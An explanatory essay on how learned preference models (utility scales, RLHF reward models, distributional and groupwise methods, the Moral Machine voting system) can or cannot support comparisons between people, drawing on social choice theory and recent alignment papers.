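# How to represent human preferences in a learned model so that people can be compared

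## What a preference model must contain to serve one person and to compare two

A preference model is a learned function or record that a computer can use to work out which of two options a person prefers, and sometimes by how much. Developers train chatbots using preference models fitted to human comparisons of answers, and economists estimate preference models from what people buy. A model can store what it has learned in different formats, such as one score per option, a list of weights, a ranking, a sum of money, or a page of text. The format mostly affects convenience and accuracy while a system serves one person, but when two people want different things, it also limits what anyone can say about the two of them together.

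A booking assistant has to find one holiday for Ana and Ben, and the only places with rooms are the coast and the mountains. Ana prefers the coast and Ben prefers the mountains. Even if the assistant could predict without error what each would choose alone, those predictions wouldn't determine which place to book, because the two choices differ.

It would help to know whether Ben would lose more at the coast than Ana would in the mountains, or whether Ben is already worse off than Ana. Economists call these interpersonal comparisons because they compare one person's gain, loss or level of wellbeing with another's. A record of what Ana and Ben each choose for themselves doesn't contain any such comparisons.

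### What one person's choices reveal

A preference model must at least rank a person's options. If Ben prefers the lake to the mountains and the mountains to the coast, a program can store those preferences as 1, 0.6 and 0 or as 100, 3 and 2, because the numbers only mark first, second and third place. This kind of information is called ordinal. Applying any increasing function to the numbers leaves Ben's choices among sure outcomes unchanged.

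A ranking of Ben's options is not enough to predict his choices between gambles, such as whether he would give up a certain week in the mountains for a ticket that might win him a week at the lake but might send him to the coast. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's choices among lotteries obey a few consistency conditions, the outcomes can be assigned numbers such that the person always takes the lottery with the higher expected value. To find Ben's numbers, we set his worst outcome (the coast) at 0 and his best (the lake) at 1. We then offer him a choice between the mountains for certain and a ticket that wins the lake with probability p and otherwise sends him to the coast, and adjust p until he no longer minds which he gets. If that happens at p = 0.6, the mountains score 0.6. These numbers are cardinal, meaning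 that they represent the relative sizes of the gaps between one person's options. For Ben, the step from coast to mountains is one and a half times the step from mountains to lake.

The choice of 0 and 1 remains arbitrary, though. If we replace every number u with au + b, where a is positive, the expected value of each lottery becomes a times the old one plus b, so the ranking of lotteries stays the same. The scale is therefore unique up to a positive affine transformation, which is why *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) can set one outcome to zero for everybody without losing anything. Other increasing functions don't preserve the ranking. Squaring Ben's numbers, for example, lowers the mountains to 0.36, so the model wrongly predicts that he would accept a 40% chance of the lake instead.

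The same number reflects both Ben's liking for mountains and his dislike of risk, so a gap measured through gambles may not equal the gap in how much he cares. This doesn't affect predictions of his choices under risk.

### Doubling Ben's numbers

Ana's utility is 1 for the coast and 0 for the mountains. Ben's is 0 for the coast and 0.6 for the mountains. A system that adds up their utilities gets 1 for the coast and 0.6 for the mountains, so it books the coast.

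If we multiply Ben's numbers by two, he has 0 for the coast, 1.2 for the mountains and 2 for the lake. The totals are now 1 for the coast and 1.2 for the mountains, so the system books the mountains. Ben's choices haven't changed. He ranks the three places as before, and he still trades the mountains for the lake ticket at exactly 60%, because 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Any multiplier above five thirds reverses the booking, although every positive multiplier fits Ben's behaviour equally well. More data about his choices can't show which multiplier is right, because they all predict the same choices.

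The doubling of Ben's numbers could mean that he has come to care twice as much, but it could equally be a change of unit, like restating lengths in half-metres instead of metres. The numbers are the same either way. The philosopher Jacob Nebel has developed a framework that separates the two cases by replacing numerical utilities with the properties they are supposed to represent. A real change in Ben's wellbeing is then distinct from a change in how someone writes it down.

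*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on training language models from human comparisons, shows that identical comparison data can come from populations with different average utilities. Suppose six people in ten prefer one answer and four prefer another. The tally is the same whether the six barely care and the four care a great deal, or the other way round. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey argue similarly that nobody can infer consumers' average utility from purchase data without some assumption about how one buyer's utility compares with another's.

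### A common unit and a common level

So comparing people requires something that ties their scales together. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, the economist Amartya Sen (1970) complained that the literature covered only two extremes, in which utilities are either fully comparable between people or not comparable at all. He classifies the cases in between by which changes to the numbers leave the real information intact. The numbers carry less information when more such changes are allowed.

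A common unit makes one point of utility count the same for two people. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, we can replace person i's welfare function Wᵢ with aWᵢ + bᵢ, where the multiplier a is the same for everyone but the shift bᵢ can differ from person to person. Doubling Ben's numbers then requires doubling Ana's too, and the coast wins again, 2 to 1.2. The ratio of Ben's gain to Ana's gain is now meaningful, which is enough to compare options by their total utility.

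A common level makes it meaningful to say that one person is better off than another. We can transform the numbers with any increasing function, as long as we apply the same function to everyone's numbers. This doesn't change whether "Ben at the coast is worse off than Ana in the mountains" is true. Maximin, the rule that helps the worst off, needs a common level but doesn't need a unit.

Shifting both of Ben's scores by the same amount doesn't change which destination the sum favours, but it can change which one is better under the rule of helping the worst off. If we add 0.5 to both, he has 0.5 at the coast and 1.1 in the mountains. The lowest score is then Ben's 0.5 at the coast and Ana's 0 in the mountains, so the worst-off rule favours the coast. If we instead subtract 0.5 from his original scores, he has −0.5 at the coast and 0.1 in the mountains, and the worst-off rule favours the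 mountains. In both cases the sum favours the coast by 0.4, as it did before the shift.

Halpern and colleagues describe one option that gives everybody 2 and another that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both options have the same sum. Squaring everyone's numbers gives the unequal option the higher sum, with an average of 5 against 4, but the equal option is better under the worst-off rule both before and after squaring.

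| What the numbers carry | Changes that lose no information | A rule they can support |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's order | A separate increasing function for each person | Majority vote between two options |
| Each person's gaps, with nothing shared | A separate multiplier and shift for each person | Majority vote between two options |
| A common level | One increasing function for everyone | Help the worst off |
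| A common unit | One multiplier for everyone, a separate shift for each person | Largest sum |
| A common unit and a common level | One multiplier and one shift for everyone | Either of the last two |

Voting is at the top of the table because it needs neither a unit nor a level. Ana's and Ben's votes each count once, whatever they feel, and here they tie. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey defend a somewhat similar measure for judging price changes. It is the median, across consumers, of the amount of money each could give up after the change and be exactly as well off as before. The median is positive only if more than half the consumers gain, and the planner never has to compare how strongly any two of them feel.

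Comparisons can also be rough. Suppose nobody can fix Ben's unit exactly, but everyone accepts that one of his points is worth between half a point and one and a half points of Ana's. The mountains then total at most 0.9 and the coast totals 1, so the coast has the higher total across the whole range. Partial comparability of this kind will settle lopsided conflicts but not close ones, which seems to be roughly how people compare each other's interests anyway.

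A comparison between people is easier or harder to justify depending on what the numbers measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that comparisons are harder to defend if wellbeing is a feeling, accessible only to the person who has it, than if it consists of satisfied desires or objective goods.

### Why not just vote?

A designer who distrusts all this might store only rankings and count votes. That works with two options, but with three it can fail even when every voter is perfectly consistent. If one person ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle, so no option is best.

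Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with more than two options, no procedure can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking while meeting three conditions (*Arrow's Theorem*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014). The procedure must respect unanimous preferences, have no dictator, and rank each pair of options only by how people rank that pair. The theorem matters for preference models because it applies to procedures that take only rankings as input, and many formats keep only rankings.

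The pairwise condition, which Arrow called independence of irrelevant alternatives, is the one that practical voting methods most often give up. The Borda count, for example, awards points by rank and adds them. In a fifteen-voter example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, option z beats option x by 52 points to 51. If one voter who prefers x to z then moves other options up and down in their ranking, x beats z by 52 to 51, even though no voter has changed their preference between the two. In the same way, a group's choice between the coast and the mountains can depend on how people rank a lake with no rooms available. Some people accept this in order to get an answer.

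Storing cardinal utilities is not enough by itself to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. Sen showed that the impossibility remains when each person has a full cardinal scale, which records how large Ben's gaps are relative to one another, but nothing connects the scales. This is probably the most useful result here for anyone designing a format. Any one of three connections between the scales removes the impossibility: a common unit, a common level, or a shared zero, such as a poverty line, which lets a planner count the people below it.

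Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, drew the broader lesson that principles for judging social welfare limit which information may count. The format in which a model stores preferences has a similar effect, often without anyone having argued for the limit it imposes. If an engineer keeps only rankings, no later user of the model can take strength of preference into account, whatever rule that user wants to apply.

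Full information does not determine the rule either. Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978 that when utilities have a common unit and a common level across people, a handful of further conditions leave two kinds of rule: those that follow the sum except perhaps in ties, and a refinement of maximin that breaks ties by comparing the next worst off. Choosing between them is a moral question that preference data cannot answer.

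### Four questions for any format

Anyone comparing formats can put the same questions to each:

1. What does the model store? It may be an order, gaps, weights or sentences. It may describe only the objects of preference, the things people want, or also the causes, which explain why they want them.
2. Which decisions does it fix for one person? A ranking of three holidays fixes the choice among those three. It leaves gambles open, and it has nothing on a fourth place.
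3. What supplies the common unit, if anything does? Candidates include a rescaling rule, money, and somebody's judgement.
4. How has anyone tested it?

Answers to the last question come in several kinds, and they test different things.

- Prediction of held-out choices: researchers hide some choices during training and count how many the model gets right. Halpern and colleagues note that a chatbot's preference model has to carry over to new answers, new prompts and new people, and success on one of these does not guarantee the others.
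- Calibration: when the model gives an option a 70% chance, people should choose it about 70% of the time.
- Distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility a method delivers.
- Axioms: a proof or a counterexample shows whether a method always meets some condition, for example that an answer everyone prefers gets the higher score.
- Agreement with people's own judgements of who gains more: ask people whether Ana or Ben has more at stake, and compare their replies with the model's numbers.

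Most of these would miss the doubling of Ben's numbers. Held-out accuracy stays the same because his predicted choices stay the same. Calibration can change in models that turn a gap in score into a probability of choosing, but it measures how consistently Ben chooses, and people can be very consistent about things that hardly matter to them. Distortion, as Halpern and colleagues define it, assumes that everyone's utilities already lie on a common scale from 0 to 1, so it cannot check that assumption. The unanimity axiom depends only on who prefers what. The remaining method, asking people who gains more, tests the comparison itself, at least as far as the people asked agree with one another.

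## One score for everyone: the reward models that train chatbots

The usual way to make a chatbot follow people's preferences is to learn one score for each answer it might give. A company shows people a prompt with two candidate answers and records which one each person picks. It trains a network on the pooled picks to score answers, then adjusts the chatbot until it tends to produce high-scoring ones. The network is called the reward model, and the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

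The pooled record doesn't show who made which pick. If Ana's picks conflict with Ben's, the model still gives each answer only one score, so fitting it has to combine their preferences somehow. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, observe that standard training largely avoids the question of how to combine them. Training still applies a rule for combining them, even though nobody had to choose one.

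### From picks to scores

Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the chance of someone picking answer x over answer y depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(x over y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The logistic function σ turns a gap of 0 into a 50% chance, a gap of 1 into 73% and a gap of 5 into 99.3%. Conversely, the gap is the logarithm of the odds. If people pick x three times in four, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is about 1.1. With thousands of answers, no set of scores will match every tally exactly, so developers choose the scores that make the observed picks most probable.

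This fixes the gaps between scores but not the zero point, because adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. Doubling every score changes the predictions, for example by turning odds of 3 to 1 into 9 to 1. So the scores seem to have a natural unit, unlike Ben's utilities, which we could double without changing any prediction.

That unit comes from how consistently people choose. Suppose Ana mildly prefers the coast to the mountains but answers carefully, so she picks the coast 99 times in 100. Ben badly wants the mountains but answers in a hurry, so he picks them 75 times in 100. If we fit scores to each of them separately, the gap between the two options is 4.6 for Ana and 1.1 for Ben, even though Ben's preference is stronger.

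We can write the chance of a pick as σ(β × utility gap), where β measures how closely a person's picks follow their utilities. We can estimate only the product of β and the utility gap from the picks, because someone with twice the β and half the utility gaps would make each pick with the same probability. Comparing score gaps between people therefore assumes that they share the same β, which gives their scores a common unit. A record of picks can't test this assumption, which is one reason economists often ask people directly how strong their preferences are, in money or in years of healthy life.

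### How careful annotators can make the result worse

Assume everyone has the same β. Suppose 60% of users gain 0.1 from getting answer x instead of y, and the other 40% gain 0.9 from getting y instead of x. On average, y is better by 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30.

| β | The 60% pick x | The 40% pick x | x wins overall | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 29% | 43% | y |
| 10 | 73% | 0.01% | 44% | y |
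| 50 | 99% | almost never | 60% | x |

With β at 10, the people who slightly prefer x pick y about a quarter of the time, which shows that they don't care much. With β at 50, they almost always pick x, so x wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher score, although nobody's utilities have changed. The higher score passes from y to x at a β of about 16.

The shape of the logistic curve explains this. Near zero the curve is almost straight, so a gap of 0.9 shifts the chance of a pick nine times as far as a gap of 0.1. Further out the curve flattens. With β at 10, the large gap shifts the chance by 50 percentage points and the small one by 23, so a gap nine times as large has only about twice the effect on picks. If the curve were straight throughout, the answer with the higher overall win rate would always be the better one on average.

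Cleaner data can therefore be less informative. A company moves down the table when it hires more careful annotators or drops the inconsistent ones.

### Pooled fitting is a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with more than two answers, the fitted scores rank the answers by their Borda count, which here means an answer's average chance of beating the other answers. Apart from a change of scale, this is the voting rule that awards points by rank. Their result covers what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a pick but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who is picking.

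When the scores fit the data best, each answer's predicted win total must equal its actual total, since otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. An answer with a higher score also has a higher predicted win total, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual wins. This proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a network free to give any answer any score. Real reward models satisfy these assumptions only roughly.

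When people always pick the answer they prefer, an answer's Borda count is also the share of other answers it beats for each person, averaged over people. If Ben prefers an answer to 80% of the alternatives, his share is 0.8, whether the answer would delight him or barely please him. Pooled fitting is therefore a kind of normalisation that turns each person's utilities into positions in a ranking, with one step up the ranking counting the same for everybody.

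Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers come from well-off families, and most of them would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students may not find out how to pay for college.

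The fitted scores do rank answers by average utility if people's deviations from that average are random in the same way for every answer. Slips and passing moods may roughly meet this condition, but the difference between rich and poor students does not, because it affects some answers far more than others. The same paper constructs a population in which the majority favours the better answer in every pair, yet the fitted scores still get part of the order wrong. It also proves that no deterministic procedure using only comparisons can recover the order of average utilities in every population.

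Giving less weight to extreme utilities can be reasonable. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to the few people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

The Borda count also rewards misreporting. Someone who wants x to come first can mark down x's strongest rival in every comparison. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that some mechanisms remove this incentive when utilities are weighted sums of an answer's features. One such mechanism decides each question by a vote that records only which side each person favors. People then gain nothing by exaggerating, but the result doesn't reflect how much they care.

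### Would a better network help?

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that a larger network can't remove disagreement between people by representing each answer in more detail.

In their example, three answers to one prompt form a voting cycle. Two thirds of picks favour the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. If the network's only input is a feature that is identical for the first and third answers, it must give them the same score and predict a 50% split, when the true split is one third to two thirds. Adding another feature lets the network distinguish all three answers, but no set of scores fits the votes. Each answer would have to score ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than the one it beats, and the score differences around a cycle always add up to zero.

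Dong and colleagues prove that the reward model's error, measured against perfect knowledge of the pooled win rates, splits exactly into two parts. The embedding loss comes from answers the network can't tell apart, and the agreement cost comes from win rates that no single score could reproduce. In experiments on joke ratings, sushi rankings and preferences between chatbot dialogues, more detailed representations reduced the embedding loss but raised the agreement cost, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

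The minimum error at intermediate detail probably comes partly from how the researchers fitted or restricted the scores. A scoring function can always ignore extra features, so adding them never raises the lowest error it could reach. The point about cycles doesn't depend on this minimum. As a network gets better at telling answers apart, more of its remaining error comes from storing only one score.

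### A spread of scores in place of one

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose is to store a distribution of scores for each answer. They call this distributional preference learning. In the simplest version the network gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the chance that x beats y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(s(x)² + s(y)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version spreads probability over a fixed set of possible scores. A wide spread marks an answer on which the feedback conflicts, and it stays wide however much data comes in, because it represents disagreement rather than a shortage of evidence.

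The researchers tested the method on a public dataset in which some annotators had compared answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The model was not given the criterion behind each comparison. They measured r², the share of variation in scores that the answers account for. It was 0.89 for a model trained on the helpfulness data, 0.77 for harmlessness and 0.53 for the two combined, so the model did detect the hidden conflict between the two criteria.

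They then took pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and counted how often each model scored the harmful response above the safe one.

| Reward model trained on the combined data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, using the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
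| Mean and spread, using the 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of scores, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed set of scores, using the 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each answer by the low end of its score distribution, a cautious rule that a single score can't support because it has no spread. Storing the spread did not help by itself, since the mean scores did worse than the ordinary reward model.

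The format is still limited for comparing people. The formula treats the scores of x and y as independent draws, so the model doesn't record whether the people who dislike x are the ones who like y. The conflict in the test was also between two sets of instructions to annotators, not between two groups of people with something at stake.

### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) quantify this damage in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every possible answer to a prompt, and picks one answer over another with probability σ(β × utility gap), where β is the same for all users. (They call β the temperature, though a larger β means less noise.) A training method uses these picks to produce a policy, which assigns a probability to each answer. They then calculate each method's distortion, the worst-case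 ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the policy delivers, assuming unlimited data. A distortion of 1 is perfect. In our example, if everyone's less-liked answer is worth 0 to them, choosing x delivers an average utility of 0.06 when 0.36 was available, a ratio of 6.

Their central quantity is

f(β) = (β/2) × (1 + e⁻ᵝ) / (1 − e⁻ᵝ),

which is close to β/2 once β is more than a few units. It equals the slope of the logistic curve at zero divided by its average slope between 0 and β, so it measures how much the curve flattens. If a user picks the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and f is 2.34.

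| Method | No limit on drift from the starting model | With a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training (RLHF) | At least about β for large β, at most f(β)² | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | f(β) | f(β) |
| Any method, one pick per user | At least f(β) | At least f(β) |

Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut that skips the separate reward model, has the same distortion as standard training in this setting.

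Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons, instead of fitting a score. For the three-answer cycle, it gives each answer a third of the time. Its bound follows from the fact that the Nash mixture wins at least half its comparisons against every rival, including the policy with the highest average utility. Straight lines above and below the logistic curve convert that win rate into a comparison of average utilities, which shows that the Nash mixture achieves at least 1/f(β) of the highest average. For standard training, the argument has to use those lines twice, which is why f appears squared.

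These bounds don't depend on the number of answers. In the classical theory, where people always pick the option they prefer, the unavoidable distortion grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options, because a pick contains no information about how strongly someone prefers it. A little noise in people's choices makes the problem much easier. At a β of 4.6, the guarantee for Nash learning is respectable for a worst case, as Gölz and colleagues describe it. Under the same conditions, with no limit on drift, the worst-case distortion for standard training could be as high as 5.5.

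The results also apply to leaderboards. Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots, ranks chatbots by fitting the same Bradley–Terry model. A lower-ranked chatbot could therefore be far more useful to the average user than the top-ranked one.

### Why one pick per person isn't enough

No method can beat f(β) if each user supplies one comparison, and the example used to prove this shows what information is missing. Suppose β = 4.6, and 19% of users value answer A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 81% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. When A is compared with any other answer, the minority picks A 99% of the time and the majority picks it 39% of the time, so A wins half of its comparisons overall. Every user values the other answers equally, so comparisons between them also split evenly.

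Every pair in the data then splits 50–50, even though A has an average utility of about 0.19 and the others have about 0.08. The data would look the same whichever answer had the higher average utility, so no method can do better than guess which one it is, and with many answers the guess will nearly always be wrong. Even infinitely many picks of the same kind wouldn't help.

Several picks from the same person can help reveal the minority, because someone who chose A over one rival is then more likely to choose it over another. The method has to use that correlation, though. Gölz and colleagues prove that the same lower bound applies to any rule that gives at most an equal share of the probability to an answer that loses every head-to-head contest. Both the Borda count and the unconstrained form of Nash learning are such rules. With many picks from each identified person, one could estimate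 everyone's utilities separately and average them, but the estimates would be comparable only if everyone shared the same β.

### The limit on drift

Developers normally limit how far training can move a chatbot from the starting model by penalising or capping the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the new distribution of answers differs from the original. This limit matters because it restricts training to answers that the starting model already gives fairly often, and those answers may have the worst-fitted scores.

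For example, let β be 10 and consider answers a, b and c. Almost everyone values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, but two people in ten thousand value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b beats c about 2.5 times in ten thousand, compared with 2.2 for a. If c appears in the training pairs some 25,000 times as often as a or b, comparisons with c dominate the fit and b gets a higher score than a. This does no harm as long as the chatbot can give c. But if the starting model almost never produces c, the cap leaves only a choice between a and b. Standard training then moves the chatbot towards b, whose average utility is 0.0002, rather than a, whose average utility is 0.1.

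Nash learning avoids this because it compares policies only with others that satisfy the same cap. Standard training does even worse if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, because its distortion then has no upper bound for a given β.

The example is contrived and depends on a large mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the starting model gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the two match, saying only that the distortion can still reach about β. The matching case is probably more important in practice, because developers often collect comparisons on their own model's outputs.

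### Following the majority in each pair

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) keeps the single score but changes how developers fit it. The paper analyses the standard fit for the case where each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features and the feature differences between answers follow a normal distribution. The fitted weights are then proportional to an average of people's weights, in which people count more when their choices are less predictable. People who nearly always know which answer they want have almost no influence. In one of the paper's examples, 70% of users gain 1 from an option and 30% lose M, and the standard fit favours the option however large M is.

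The sign estimator uses only the direction of the majority in each pair. It chooses scores that agree with as many individual picks as possible. Standard fitting matches the percentages as closely as possible, so a 90% win counts as stronger evidence than a 55% win. To switch, developers would replace the loss function and leave the rest of the training code unchanged.

Fitting a single score for everyone recovers the order of average utilities if disagreement is symmetric, meaning that deviations above and below the average follow the same pattern. The majority in every pair then favours the answer with the higher average. The method recovers only this order or, if utilities are weighted sums, the relative sizes of the average weights. It does not recover how far apart the average utilities are.

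In one test, GPT-4o-mini played 200 personas built from long survey interviews and gave its probability of preferring each answer in 43,834 pairs. The researchers measured the angle between the fitted weights and the true average weights, where 0° is perfect and 90° means no relation. The sign estimator reduced the angle from 63° with the standard fit to 41°, and it reduced the share of pairs on which the fitted score disagreed with the true average from 12% to 8%. The personas did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method is somewhat robust to violations of it. However, the researchers computed the "true" average by adding up the personas' fitted utilities, which assumes that those utilities share a common unit.

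The symmetry assumption also rules out the conflicts that matter most here, in which many people have a little at stake, a few have a lot, and following the majority is wrong. In our example with β at 50, x wins 60% of comparisons, and Aouad and colleagues' method would favour x just as the standard fit does. The same goes for the Pell Grant and for the 30% who lose M.

### Different answers for different groups

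A guarantee about the average over all users can hold even when some groups do badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that a chatbot with user accounts can use custom instructions, settings and stored memories to give different people different answers. Their method, groupwise learning from human feedback, takes a list of groups fixed in advance. The groups may overlap, so one person might be a parent, a coffee expert and under thirty.

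The algorithm keeps one mixture of answers for each group and serves each user a weighted blend of the mixtures for their groups. After each pick, it updates every group the user belongs to. With one pick per user and enough users, the distortion within every group is at most f(β), measured against the best single mixture for that group. The number of users required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it also grows as the smallest group shrinks.

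The worst case is no better than before, because group membership might be unrelated to preferences. Distortion improves when the two are related. If nearly all the members of a group have the same favourite answer, and the cap on drift permits it, that group's distortion approaches 1.

Brodkey and colleagues tried this on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They trained on one simulated pick per person, derived from the ratings, and measured the results on other people's ratings. In the worst-off of six groups, distortion averaged 1.08 with the groupwise method and 1.28 with Nash learning. Serving coffees at random gave 1.12, so Nash learning, which learns what suits everyone on average, did worse for that group than random choice. A parallel study used ratings that a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave to six explanations of why the sky is blue while playing different personas.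 The corresponding figures were 1.07 for the groupwise method, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for random answers.

Both studies treat rescaled ratings as utilities, so a point on Ana's rating scale counts the same as a point on Ben's. Much of the gain comes from being able to give people different things. This works for coffee and for most questions people ask a chatbot, but it doesn't help when one decision affects several people at once, as when Ana and Ben have to share a holiday.

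## A list of weights for each person: the Moral Machine and organ allocation

Instead of pooling everyone's picks, a system can keep a separate model for every person. The simplest kind describes options by features that everyone shares and stores each person as a list of weights, one per feature. If holidays differ in hours of sunshine and kilometres of footpath, Ben's list might be 1 for each hour and 3 for each kilometre. An option's utility is the weighted sum of its features:

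u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Unlike a ranking, the list of weights covers places Ben has never considered, as long as someone has measured their features. It is also quick to learn. When Ben picks x over y, the weighted sum of the differences between their features (x minus y) must be positive, which rules out every list that would favour y. Without this structure, learning can be impractical. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) considers two people whose utilities rise with every feature but can otherwise take any form. In the worst case, the number of comparisons needed to find the option with the highest total utility grows exponentially with the number of features.

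The format is rigid, though, because each extra hour of sunshine must be worth as much as the last. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give the example of three options that have 0, 1 and 2 units of a single feature. A weight can rank them in ascending or descending order but not in any of the other four orders, so a designer would have to add another feature to represent someone who likes the middle option best.

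The overall size of the weights in Ben's list is as arbitrary as the unit of his utilities. It doesn't affect his own choices, but it does affect the total when the system adds his utilities to Ana's.

### The Moral Machine voting system

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. The car might hit a wall and kill its three passengers, one of them a young girl, or swerve and kill an athlete and his dog crossing on a red light. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18.25 million of these comparisons from 1.3 million voters, about 14 per voter, to build a system that decides such cases. The features describe the victims, for example their number, age, gender, health and species.

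The system learns a list of weights for each voter. It assumes that a voter's utility for an option varies randomly around the weighted sum, with a variance of ½. The difference between two options then has a variance of 1, and the chance of picking x over y is

Φ(w · (x − y)),

where w · (x − y) is the weighted sum of the differences. This is nearly the Bradley–Terry model, with the cumulative normal curve Φ in place of the logistic one.

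The system then averages the voters' lists of weights into one. In the resulting model, everyone shares the same weights, and random variation accounts for all disagreement. The model gives each possible ranking of the options a probability, which the system treats as the share of voters who hold that ranking. A voting rule could then use these shares to choose the winner.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of voting rule hardly matters. The option with the highest weighted sum wins, or at least ties, under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up someone's ranking. The Borda count and most other familiar rules meet these conditions. This holds because if a scores higher than b, every ranking with a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped, so a has at least as much support as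 b in every respect. The system can therefore pick the option with the highest score without counting votes.

This guarantee applies to the summary model, and the real voters might vote differently. Suppose 60% of voters favour x by a gap of 2 and 40% favour y by a gap of 4. Their individual models predict that x would get 59% of the vote. But the average gap in favour of x is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, so the system picks y. Averaging the lists of weights amounts to adding up utilities, even though the last step is called a vote.

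The unit of utility comes from giving every voter the same variance of ½, which is the same assumption as a shared β. A gap of 4 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that someone cares twice as much as a gap of 2, which is what would make adding utilities an improvement on voting. More consistent voters get larger weights and therefore more influence. With only 14 answers per voter, some voters' answers will probably fit a list of weights perfectly. Doubling those weights always makes the answers more probable, so no finite weights fit best. The limit set by the fitting procedure then determines how much influence those voters have.

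The paper makes a related criticism of a parallel study of kidney exchange by Freedman and colleagues, which derived weights from choice probabilities and used them as the social value of treating different patients. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that if people prefer a young patient to an old one with a probability of 0.9, the young patient isn't necessarily worth nine times as much to society. The same doubt applies to averaging the voters' weights, since they also come from choice probabilities.

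The researchers checked the learning and averaging steps on simulated voters before using the real data. Such simulations can show that a method recovers the correct weights, but not that two voters' weights are on the same scale.

### How long should each list be?

One remedy is to scale everyone's list of weights to the same length, but length can be measured in more than one way. Suppose there are two features. Ana cares only about the first, so her weights are (1, 0), and Ben cares equally about both, so his are (0.5, 0.5). They must share either an option with features (1, 0), which Ana prefers, or one with features (0, 2.7), which Ben prefers.

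| Rule for length | Ana's weights | Ben's weights | Total for (1, 0) | Total for (0, 2.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights add up to 1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| Squares of the weights add up to 1 | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.71 | 1.91 |

The second rule scales each person's weights so that their Euclidean length, the length of an arrow with those coordinates, is 1. It multiplies Ben's weights by 1.41 and leaves Ana's alone, so the shared choice switches to Ben's favourite even though neither person's preferences have changed.

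Choosing either rule means deciding how much Ana's and Ben's preferences count, even though both rules look neutral. Switching from the first rule to the second leaves the list of someone with a single concern unchanged and increases the influence of people with several. With six features, the influence of someone who cares equally about all of them rises by a factor of 2.45, the square root of six.

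Changing a feature's units, for example from kilometres to half-kilometres, can also change where Ana and Ben go on holiday. If we measure the second feature in half-units, the second option becomes (0, 5.4) and Ben's weights become (0.5, 0.25), which lead to the same choices as before. Rescaling his weights to add up to 1 again gives (0.67, 0.33). The totals are now 1.67 and 1.8, so Ben's favourite wins under the first rule too.

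### Combining ranks instead of weights

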